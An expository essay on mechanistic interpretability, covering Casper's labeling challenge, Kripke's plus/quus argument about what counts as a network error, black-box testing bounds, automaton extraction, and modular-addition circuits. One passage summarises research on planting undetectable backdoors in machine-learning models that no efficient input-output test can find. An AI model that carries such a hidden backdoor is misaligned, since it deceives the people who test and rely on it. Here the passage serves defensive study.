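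In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim (writing as StefanHex, 2023) reported that they had understood the labeling mechanism but had not found the original labeling function, the program Casper had asked for. They argued that nobody could feasibly read the labeling function from the weights, because the network had never learned it. The network had mostly memorized the training pairs in a compressed form and filled in the gaps between them. They did not consider this a failure, since they had wanted to know what the network was doing and did not expect knowing the labeling function to improve their predictions of its behavior.

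That last expectation is doubtful. Calculating the two filters from x and y with attention frozen gave a result that matched the full network on 91.5% of pairs, while the target function, Casper's program, matches it on 98.6%. Casper's program is therefore better for predicting the network's output without running it, although it is wrong on the other 1.4% of pairs and does not describe how the network works.

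The exact amount added in step 3, 5.5, also could not be recovered from any network, even one that agreed with the target on every input. Before that step, z is always a whole number, so adding any amount from 5 up to, but not including, 6 would give each input the same label as adding 5.5.

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He agreed that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had made a strong case, but he thought it counted against the common hope that neural networks learn compact programs that researchers can extract. This network seemed to label a point by interpolating from its neighbors. He also concluded that even a perfect understanding of a network will not reveal the rule behind its training data if the network never learned that rule. This limits "microscope AI", the idea that people could learn about the world by examining a network trained on data about it. One small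 network, trained on a deliberately awkward function, is weak evidence about networks in general, and some other networks have learned a neat rule. Casper also relied on wider evidence, including theoretical work and the difficulty researchers have had in interpreting networks.

He still wondered why the network's mistakes all lay near the curved boundaries between regions of 0s and 1s, when it had done well on the irregular stripes that step 2 produces.

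In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, Rick Goldstein (2023) suggested that the network stores the points where the label switches for each x and compares y with them. For any given x, the label switches at most twice as y runs from 0 to 112. For x = 40 it switches between y = 64 and y = 65, so the network would subtract 64.5 from y and check the sign. The stripes would be easy for such a network because step 2 depends only on x, and the network can store its effect for each x without computing x^1.5. Telling which side of a switching point y is on takes more precision. In a later analysis, Goldstein found that a linear readout of the state after attention could recover x every time but y only 78% of the time. A network with an imprecise value of y would make its mistakes next to the switching points.

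On this view, the network has a coherent procedure with imprecise cutoffs, and it is misleading to contrast interpolation with having an algorithm. Goldstein found that four of the network's 1,024 neurons in one layer could reproduce 98.7% of its outputs on their own. To check that the procedure could work, he set another transformer's weights by hand, and it matched the target on every pair, though this does not show that Casper's network works the same way. A linear readout after attention predicted 85.2% of the original network's outputs but only 75.5% of the hand-built one's, which made Goldstein slightly less confident in the hypothesis, although a revised version reached 84.0%. He also pointed out that if his account was right and the earlier one wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to expose the error.

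The two analyses give conflicting accounts of the mechanism, but nobody disputes the outputs, because anyone can run the network on all 12,769 pairs and list where its output differs from the target.

### Plus and quus

Everyone who worked on the challenge called these departures mistakes. If the network outputs 0 at (40, 65), where the target is 1, but has done exactly the arithmetic its weights specify, what makes the 0 an error?

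Kripke raised a general form of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out his example. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that she has always used "plus" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

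If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both plus and quus. The skeptic accepts that 68 and 57 sum to 125 and that she remembers her past answers correctly, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. Such a fact would have to pick out plus over quus and show why she ought to answer 125.

Kripke objects to the view that meaning plus consists in being disposed to answer with the sum, even in cases that never come up. He argues that a person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Imagining someone with a bigger brain and a longer life does not help, because nobody knows what such a person would say.

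This objection doesn't apply to Casper's network. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all, so its dispositions rule out any quus-like rival function. A larger network may have too many inputs to try, but its weights still determine every output. The same weights would give the same outputs even if Casper had never written his labeling program.

Dispositions are much worse at explaining error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If her dispositions determine which function she means, then she means some function other than plus and never gets it wrong, although we would like to say that she means plus and makes a systematic mistake. By the same reasoning, the rule that Casper's network follows gives 0 at (40, 65), and every network, even one with random weights, follows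 its own rule perfectly.

We can't make room for error just by asking what a system would do if nothing malfunctioned, because what counts as a malfunction depends on which program we take the system to be running. Kripke took up this proposal in a 1984 lecture on machines, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) illustrates the argument with "nultiplication", a function that gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit and zero beyond it. A machine built to multiply will eventually run out of memory or break down, but the same behavior may be a fault in one program and a correct step in another. We rarely notice this because people built our computers and we know what they intended. If a machine had fallen from the sky, we could not tell from its physical properties alone when it was malfunctioning.

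The appeal to malfunctions applies to a different kind of error from the one at (40, 65). A faulty chip can make a computer depart from the network's formula, and we can call that a malfunction relative to the formula. But the formula itself gives 0 at (40, 65), so perfect hardware would give the same answer.

To say that the network follows the simplest function that approximately fits its outputs, and that the remaining outputs are errors, we would need a measure of simplicity. Kripke considered this reply too, and remarked that nobody had worked out the relevant measure. Casper's program is short and leaves about 180 exceptions, while the same program with a list of the exceptions is longer and leaves none. A measure of simplicity would have to specify how many extra lines of program are worth adding to remove one exception, and the weights do not determine that number.

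Some philosophers reject Kripke's argument about machines. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) defends the usual definition of physical computation, which he thinks can meet the objections without becoming circular. If he is right, we can safely say which function a machine computes even when the function has infinitely many inputs. We would still need a reason to judge the machine by a different function from the one it computes.

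Language models offer a close match to Kripke's quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, found that models trained on addition were almost always right for numbers of the lengths they had seen in training, but that their accuracy collapsed for longer ones. They take this as evidence that the models had not acquired the rule. It does show that the models do not compute addition over all lengths, but calling the wrong sums failures assumes that the models should be adding. Kripke's solution was that a community of speakers corrects its members according to a shared practice. Barman and colleagues observe that a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is a fixed record of what people judged correct.

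Kripke said that the relation between meaning and future use is "normative, not descriptive", and philosophers have argued about how strong an "ought" he meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he said in a 2021 seminar that he had meant only a hypothetical one. Someone who means plus, and wants to use the word that way, ought to answer 125. We can easily find an "ought" of this kind for a network. If we want Casper's labels, the output at (40, 65) should be 1, but we can't learn from the weights whether we want those labels.

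### Purposes, training and the bare function

The word "function" can be confusing here because outside mathematics it often means a purpose. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) call it a platitude that software has a function in this sense, since people devise it to perform a task. Some theories define computation partly by purpose. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose purpose, or teleological function, is to process its inputs according to a rule. On this view, a system that fails to follow the rule miscomputes. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) similarly argues that a mechanism is computational if it works by a rule and different materials could carry out its functions. One of its examples of a rule is the weighted sum followed by ReLU.

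By that rule, nothing goes wrong at (40, 65), because every neuron does what it should. If the purpose of the whole network is to reproduce the target, its output of 0 there is a miscomputation. But the network was also meant as a puzzle, and Casper thought that its imperfect match with the target was part of the point, because real networks seldom learn a neat program. The 0 is not a failure if the network is judged by that purpose.

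An account based on purpose thus needs someone to say which purpose counts. In computer science, the designer's specification usually decides this. *A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* uses Kripke's argument to object that if no fact about designers' minds settles what they mean, their intentions cannot settle the function of what they build. This objection has less force when the specification is a finite table. Whatever Casper meant by "less than", his program produced 12,769 labels, and the label at (40, 65) is 1. But we still have to appeal to Casper's purpose in training the network to explain why it ought to match the table.

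Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a more basic objection. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* reports his argument that what a machine computes depends on how an outside "mapmaker" divides its physical states into symbols, and that this undermines theories like Piccinini's. The objection changes little for Casper's network, because Casper stated which numbers the inputs and outputs stand for. It would matter for a machine of unknown origin whose inputs and outputs no one had explained.

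Perhaps training can give a network a purpose without any appeal to intentions. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan explain biological functions by past selection. On this view, the heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Training has a similar history, since each step changes the weights in a direction that lowers the error on the training labels. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, notes that during training the parts of a network take on specialized roles that the designers often did not foresee. An account based on selection could explain how a neuron comes to have a purpose that nobody gave it. Burgess rejects this account of hearts. He says that evolution has no intentions, so we can say what a heart does but not what it is for.

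Even if selection gives rise to purposes, it is too coarse to settle this case. If (40, 65) was among the training pairs, training pushed the output there toward 1, and the 0 is a failure by that standard. If Casper held the pair back, no training step favored 1 over 0 at that input. The changes to the weights fit two descriptions equally well: training selected for agreement with Casper's program, which gives 1, or it selected for agreement on the training pairs alone. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) draws the same lesson from quus, that any function fitting the observed examples can be a valid way of extending them. About 160 of the network's roughly 180 disagreements with the target were on pairs it had never seen, so a selection account has trouble counting most of what people call the network's mistakes as mistakes.

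Egan holds that a device's causal organization, rather than its purpose, fixes the mathematical function it computes. Whether computing that function is useful depends on the task and the surroundings. On this view, the output 0 at (40, 65) is part of the function the network computes. The network computes that function correctly, but that function differs slightly from the one Casper wanted. If he had later chosen a different labeling program, he might have judged the output differently, but the network would still have computed the same function.

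This approach is better for determining which function a network computes, because people who disagree about what the network is for can still agree on the answer. On its own, it does not define what counts as an error in the network's formula, so anyone who reports errors has to say what they are comparing the outputs with. If the network outputs "cat" for the photograph of a cat that a worker labeled "dog", it does what the developer wanted, but a developer who measures accuracy against the labels will count that output as a mistake.

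## How far can testing inputs and outputs settle which function it is?

Testing settles the question when someone can try every input, as with the 12,769 pairs of Casper's second network. The tester does not need the weights or any idea of how the network works. The network only has to give the same output every time it gets the same input.

Computers can test every input even in some large domains. An input of 32 bits has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer testing a million a second can get through in 72 minutes. With 64 bits, though, a computer testing a billion a second would need about 585 years. Text has even more possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ texts of just five tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a checker that sees only inputs and outputs, and must never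 approve a wrong network, needs in the worst case about as many queries as there are inputs. The network could be wrong on any input the checker leaves out.

### What random tests can show

The alternative is to test a sample. Suppose a description of a network is wrong on a fraction r of all inputs. One random test misses the error with probability 1 − r, so n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) uses this formula to measure how far random tests can replace certainty. When r is 3/n, the formula gives about 5%. If n tests find no error, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, meaning that if the rate were any higher, the tests would have found an error at least 95% of the time.

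After 10,000 random tests without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 0.03%, which is excellent for many purposes. But there are 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible 64-bit inputs, and 0.03% of them is about 5.5 × 10¹⁵. A description could be wrong on that many inputs and still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test. Lowering the bound to a single input would take about 3 × 2⁶⁴ random tests, three times as many as testing every input once.

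Whether the remaining errors matter depends on the function. The Jane Street network returned 0 for almost every input, so the description "it always returns 0" would pass any realistic number of random tests, but it omits the rare exceptions, which were what people wanted to know about. Angluin analyzes a similar case, in which the tester knows that a function accepts exactly one string of n bits and must find it. This can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries, because each query may rule out only the string tested. An approximately correct answer takes far fewer. If a moderate number of random tests all miss the string, the tester can name almost any untested string and will probably be wrong on very few inputs.

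The 3/n rule also has two conditions. First, the tests must come from the inputs that the claim is about. Alex's first checks of the MD5 guess gave him no information about strings longer than 32 characters, where the guess was wrong. Second, the tester must choose the description before seeing the results, because someone who looks through thousands of candidates for one that fits the tests may find one that fits by luck.

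Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, give a bound that allows for this. Before testing, one gives every candidate program a weight p, with the weights adding up to 1. Then, with 95% confidence, every candidate that passes all n tests has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/p) + ln 20) / n

If there is only one candidate, p is 1 and the formula gives the 3/n rule, since ln 20 is about 3. A candidate with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ that passes 10,000 tests gets a bound of 0.72%, about 24 times the 0.03% that the 3/n rule gives. Plausible descriptions need fewer tests than far-fetched ones to reach the same bound, but the weights cannot be based on the tests.

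Random testing takes little compute and requires no access to the inside of a network, so any method of deducing a network's accuracy from its weights has to compete with it.

### Learning by asking questions

A tester who chooses each input based on earlier answers can sometimes learn a function exactly, even over infinitely many inputs. Angluin studied two kinds of question. In a membership query, the tester asks whether a particular input belongs to the unknown set. In an equivalence query, the tester proposes a complete description of the set and asks whether it is correct. If not, the reply includes a counterexample, an input for which the description is wrong.

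Her L* algorithm, published in 1987, uses both kinds to learn a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The machine reads a string one symbol at a time, moves from state to state, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in.

Suppose a network accepts a string of bits if the number of 1s is a multiple of three, counting zero as a multiple, and the learner does not know this. L* asks about the empty string and 0, which the network accepts, and then about 1, 10 and 11, which it rejects. A machine with two states fits all five answers: it accepts until it reads a 1 and then rejects forever. L* proposes this machine in an equivalence query and gets back the counterexample 111, which the network accepts. So 1 and 11 cannot lead to the same state, because adding another 1 to each gives different results. L* now records what happens after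 an extra 1 as well:

| Strings | Accepted? | Accepted with a 1 added at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty), 0, 111 | yes | no |
| 1, 10 | no | no |
| 11, 110 | no | yes |

The answers fall into three patterns, so the new machine has three states, which track the count of 1s and reset at every third 1. The answer to the second equivalence query is "yes", so L* has identified the function exactly, for strings of every length, after querying eleven strings.

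The last "yes" is essential because the eleven answers also fit a network that counts correctly up to a thousand symbols and rejects everything longer. No membership query about a short string could distinguish the two.

Anyone can answer a membership query about a real network by running it, but nobody has a general way to answer an equivalence query. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent ReLU language model and every automaton that assigns probabilities to strings, whether the two agree on all strings. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Restricting the comparison to a finite set of strings makes the problem decidable, but it is still at least as hard as any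 problem that a computer can solve in exponential time.

The undecidability proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a network on a real machine rounds its numbers, so it has only finitely many states and is in principle a finite automaton. This is little help in practice, because a state made up of 100 numbers with 32 bits each can take up to 2³²⁰⁰ values.

Angluin instead uses random tests to answer equivalence queries. If a test exposes an error, it serves as the counterexample. If none does, the learner treats the answer as "yes", and its description is then probably approximately correct, with the same kind of bound as before.

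### Automata from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a better substitute by looking inside the network. Their program sorts the network's possible states into a few groups and treats each group as one state of a second, rough automaton. It then compares this automaton with the one L* proposed. If the two classify a string differently, the program runs the network on that string to check which is right. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program splits one of its groups and compares again.

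The method worked well on networks trained to imitate small automata. In 36 of 54 experiments with random automata, it recovered the exact automaton that had supplied the training labels. But Weiss and colleagues warn that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network, since both can be wrong in the same way.

One network was trained to recognize simple email addresses ending in .com, .net or a .co address with a country code. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the program found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 tests without an error give an upper bound of 0.15% on the error rate, but only for strings like the ones in the test set. Weiss and colleagues had made the negative examples by altering valid addresses,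 and these evidently did not expose the mistake. A version of the program that answered equivalence queries by random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample beyond the one it had started with, which is unsurprising because hardly any random string looks like an email address.

Weiss and colleagues knew that "this network recognizes email addresses" was false, but they had no true description to replace it. The last automaton that L* proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The researchers suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

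Later work has extended the method to other kinds of network. Marzouk and de la Higuera report that Weiss and colleagues later extracted probabilistic automata from recurrent language models, using sampling for the equivalence queries. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks whose inputs are lists of numbers instead of symbols from a small alphabet, and uses recorded runs instead of queries.

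Transformers are harder to identify from their inputs and outputs. Agarwal and colleagues show how to approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, in which every transition carries a number. Their procedure records the network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With 50,000 tokens and a length of two, this requires testing about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token texts, so in this form the method suits only small vocabularies.

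For large language models, researchers have settled for coarser descriptions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small automata from records of the steps that language-model agents take. These automata help predict an agent's next step and whether it will fail, but they cover the order of the steps and leave out most of the function from text to tokens.

### Differences that no efficient test can find

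The email network's mistakes were accidental, but someone who wants to hide a difference can make it much harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can deliver a network that differs from an honest one on inputs the supplier chooses, but no efficient test of inputs and outputs can find even one input where the two differ. For certain training methods, they also proved that no efficient procedure can tell the altered network from an honest one, even with access to its weights and training data.

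"Efficient" means running in polynomial time, so the theorem does not cover a network with few enough possible inputs to test them all. The theorem is consistent with the 3/n rule, because the altered inputs are so rare among ordinary ones that the error rate is tiny. It shows that a network can have a tiny error rate and still make errors that someone could exploit.

It gives no reason to think that ordinary training creates such differences. Passing many varied tests is still good evidence when the network comes from a trusted source. When the supplier is untrusted, the same results are much weaker evidence about rare inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues instead discuss ways to check how the supplier trained the network.

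### Language models as testers

L* succeeds because the form of the answer is known in advance. People who study an unfamiliar function usually have to guess its form too, and since 2023 researchers have measured how well language models can do this.

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions whose true definitions they knew. Some functions work on numbers and some on strings. Others imitate parts of a language model, for example by giving high values to words connected with road transport. A language model could run a function on inputs of its choice and then had to describe it in words, in code, or both. These were the scores in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model tested:

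| Functions | Standard for success | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The code's average squared error is under a tenth of the function's average square | 12% | 33% |
| Strings | The code is right on ten test inputs | 13% | 23% |
| Strings | A judge can use the description to pick the true example out of three | 66% | 82% |
| Word associations | As above | 39% | 56% |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | As above | 37% | 78% |

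The two rows for strings show that GPT-4's measured success depends on the standard. Its descriptions were usually good enough to recognize an example (guessing would score 33%), but its code usually failed to reproduce the outputs. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

Some failures came from too little testing. In part of the benchmark, the function behaves differently on a small region of its domain, and the models often missed that region. A description that misses such a region can still pass the standard for numeric functions. For example, a function might return the absolute value of x from −128 to 128, except between 0 and 5, where it returns about 64. The description "absolute value" is wrong on that whole interval, but its error score is only about 0.013, well under the limit of 0.1.

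Other failures occurred even when no data was missing. GPT-4 tested one function at every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs dropped steeply between 5 and 7. It then reported that the drop was between −6 and 0.

These scores are now only of historical interest, and later benchmarks are more demanding. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write programs equivalent to 1,114 hidden Python functions. For each function, a model could see 30 input-output examples, including ones it chose, and could twice submit a program to tools that searched for a counterexample. These are Angluin's two kinds of query, but the second is imperfect because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. The best of the 18 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on 52.7% of the functions.

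Choosing the inputs well makes a large difference. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten random examples but kept improving when it could choose its own. The same chosen examples helped less when they were simply given to it, so part of the benefit came from testing its own guesses. Chan and Cotterell automate the choice by having a language model write many candidate programs, then testing the input whose output should narrow them down most. To separate plus from quus, for example, their method would have to test a sum that includes a number of at least 57. The method raised accuracy on CodeARC by up to 22 percentage points.

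In *ChiProgramBench*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) asked agents to rebuild 18 computer circuits that they could run but not inspect. The agents had six hours per attempt, and a rebuilt circuit had to match the original on every hidden test, at every clock tick. Only 15.7% of the 648 attempts succeeded. When the pins were unlabeled, GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 20 of 54 attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 21, while no other model succeeded in more than seven.

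Recognizing a circuit was much easier than reproducing it. In 183 of the 324 attempts with unlabeled pins, the agent correctly named the type of circuit and used that knowledge, but only 44 of those attempts passed every test. Telling the agents what the circuit was for and what each pin did left the number of full passes unchanged, at 51. A name like "Ethernet controller" or "image decoder" covers many circuits that differ in timing and in rare cases.

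On the Ethernet circuit, Claude Opus 5.5 passed all 169 tests in five of its six attempts. In the other attempt, it tested addresses near the edge of the local network and corrected its design based on the results, but it never tried 255.255.255.255, the address that means "everyone on this network". The original circuit broadcasts packets sent to that address, but the copy looked up a route for them, as it would for packets to a distant machine. The copies from the five passing attempts may not be exact either. Gou and colleagues note that passing their finite set of tests does not establish equivalence.

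## What does it look like to work out a network's algorithm in full?

Testing a network doesn't show what it does on untested inputs. We may be able to say more if we find the network's algorithm, but we have to check that it is the right one. That is easiest on a network small enough to run on every input. The standard example is addition mod p, which gives the remainder when x + y is divided by p. The XOR example is the case p = 2, and adding hours on a 12-hour clock is the case p = 12.

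Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add mod 113. It has 12,769 possible inputs, the same number as Casper's second network. They trained it on 30% of the pairs of numbers, and it soon got those right while doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. Unlike Casper's network, this one fully learned the rule behind its labels, and Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds.

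### Addition on a circle

The network first looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each input. Nanda and colleagues found that these lists consist almost entirely of sines and cosines. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the input a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/p. Each step from a to a + 1 turns the point by k/p of a full circle, so adding two inputs corresponds to adding their angles.

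The network has only the sines and cosines to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry are enough:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The products come from the attention step and the hidden layer that follows it. Here the proportions in which attention copies information rise and fall as waves, so copying multiplies one wave by another. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

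cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

This last step is just a weighted sum, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers in the output weights.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle here is 2πk(a + b − c)/p, so p must divide k(a + b − c). Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, p must divide a + b − c. The cosine is therefore 1 when c is the right answer, the remainder of a + b divided by p, and less than 1 for every other c.

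Take p = 7, k = 2, a = 3 and b = 6. The right answer is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. Each step turns the point by 2/7 of a circle, about 103 degrees, which puts 3 at (0.6235, −0.7818) and 6 at (−0.2225, −0.9749). The identities give

cos 9w = 0.6235 × (−0.2225) − (−0.7818) × (−0.9749) = −0.901

sin 9w = (−0.7818) × (−0.2225) + 0.6235 × (−0.9749) = −0.434

The answer 2 sits at this same point, so its score is (−0.901)² + (−0.434)² = 1. The answer 5 sits at (−0.901, 0.434), and its score is (−0.901)² − (0.434)² = 0.623. The table lists every answer's score at this frequency and the other two.

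| Answer c | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads its closest rivals by 0.38. With all three, it leads by 3.5, whereas tripling the size of one wave would give a lead of only 1.13. The waves all peak at the right answer, but each is nearly as high at different wrong answers, so these near-peaks cancel when the waves are added.

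For p = 113, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an error of 8 moves the wave through 112/113 of a turn, so that wrong answer scores 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 on the wave with k = 35. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest about 2.6.

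### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested the formula by replacing or removing parts of the network and measuring the loss, which is the error that training reduces. The loss falls toward 0 as the network gives more probability to the right answers. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replace the scores with the best-fitting sum of the five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
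| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with simple wave formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer that the formula uses, a sine and a cosine for each frequency | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does no better than chance without the ten directions. The other changes leave it performing as well as before or better, which suggests that the parts outside the formula mostly hindered it slightly.

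Whether the formula is exact depends on what counts as the output. It only approximates the scores, since the five cosines account for 95% of their variation, but it seems to describe the top answer perfectly. A single wrong answer among the roughly 8,900 pairs held back from training would have raised the average loss to at least 8 × 10⁻⁵, over 300 times its actual value.

Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, used the same formula. Each used three or four frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks.

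### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock. They found that a small change in a network's design could lead it to learn a different procedure.

They trained transformers to add mod 59. In some they fixed the attention proportions, so attention could no longer multiply waves and simply averaged the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies halfway between the two directions, and its distance from the center is the absolute value of cos(w(a − b)/2). All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only needs to tell which line a midpoint is near, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This takes absolute values, which ReLU units can compute, instead of products. The score for each answer is

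|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. With p = 7 and k = 2, the pairs (1, 1), (3, 6) and (0, 2) all have the answer 2. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, but the pizza gives it scores of 1, 0.90 and 0.22. The last score is low because 0 and 2 lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the center and its direction is hard to determine.

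Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of embeddings in a network with fixed attention and compared its scores with the pizza and clock formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy was only 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The full network had three more circles, which worked best for the pairs that the first three handled badly, and with all six it got every pair right.

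The clock and pizza algorithms do not account for all the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later study.

### Inside the hidden layer

Both accounts described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs but not how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that step by listing the layer's outputs for every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that such a list gives no understanding of how the layer works, and looked for a formula in its weights.

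They studied networks of the pizza type. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, each neuron computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), where the shift φ differs from neuron to neuron. Its output weight for the answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the shift. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like adding the areas of thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve, and with more and more neurons the total approaches an integral over all values of φ:

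∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

No single neuron computes the score. It appears only in the sum, where the unwanted parts of the neurons' outputs cancel.

In the main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also derived upper limits on this error of 48% to 70% from the weights, without running the network on every pair. These limits are loose because the method cannot account for errors that cancel between neighboring rectangles. They still show that the explanation is at least partly right, since a limit of 100% would leave open the possibility that the integral explains nothing.

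Of 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100, the measured errors were all under 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

Although the main network used the pizza procedure, the clock formula fitted its final scores better, explaining 98% of the variation compared with the pizza formula's 86%. Anyone who looked only at the scores would therefore have picked the wrong algorithm. Yip and colleagues traced the clock formula's better fit to a second, weaker wave that most neurons carry at twice the main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's score for just those pairs where the pizza factor is small.

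### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by McCracken and colleagues, argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 5 and by 7 identify any number from 0 to 34. If the remainder after division by 5 is 3, the number must be 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28 or 33, and of these only 18 has a remainder of 4 after division by 7. A prime like 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but the wave with k = 14 still picks out answers about eight apart, and the other waves rule out all but one of them. This is a fair description of how the five frequencies work together, and it applies to both procedures because it leaves out how a network produces its waves.

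Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the two kinds of network are also the same in their details. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and plotted the values entering the hidden layer for one frequency. A clock should put all the points on the rim of a circle, but in both networks the points filled the whole disc, as expected of a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

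Their plots concern the values entering the hidden layer, whereas Zhong and colleagues had told the two types apart mainly by the final scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) reports clock-like scores in every network it tested on addition mod 31. These results are compatible, since the network that Yip and colleagues studied had a pizza procedure and nearly clock-like scores. The paper also shows that a good fit may prove little. The clock formula explains 81% of the variation in artificial scores made with the pizza formula, and vice versa. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported is good evidence for the form of the scores, but much weaker evidence that the network multiplies waves to get them.

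The fullest recent account covers a simpler network without attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 hidden neurons to add mod 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, the output shift was again twice the input shift, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. For the theory, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring, which allows an exact calculation. Averaged over all shifts, the neurons of one frequency give the answer c the score

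½ cos w(a + b − c) + ¼ cos w(2a − c) + ¼ cos w(2b − c)

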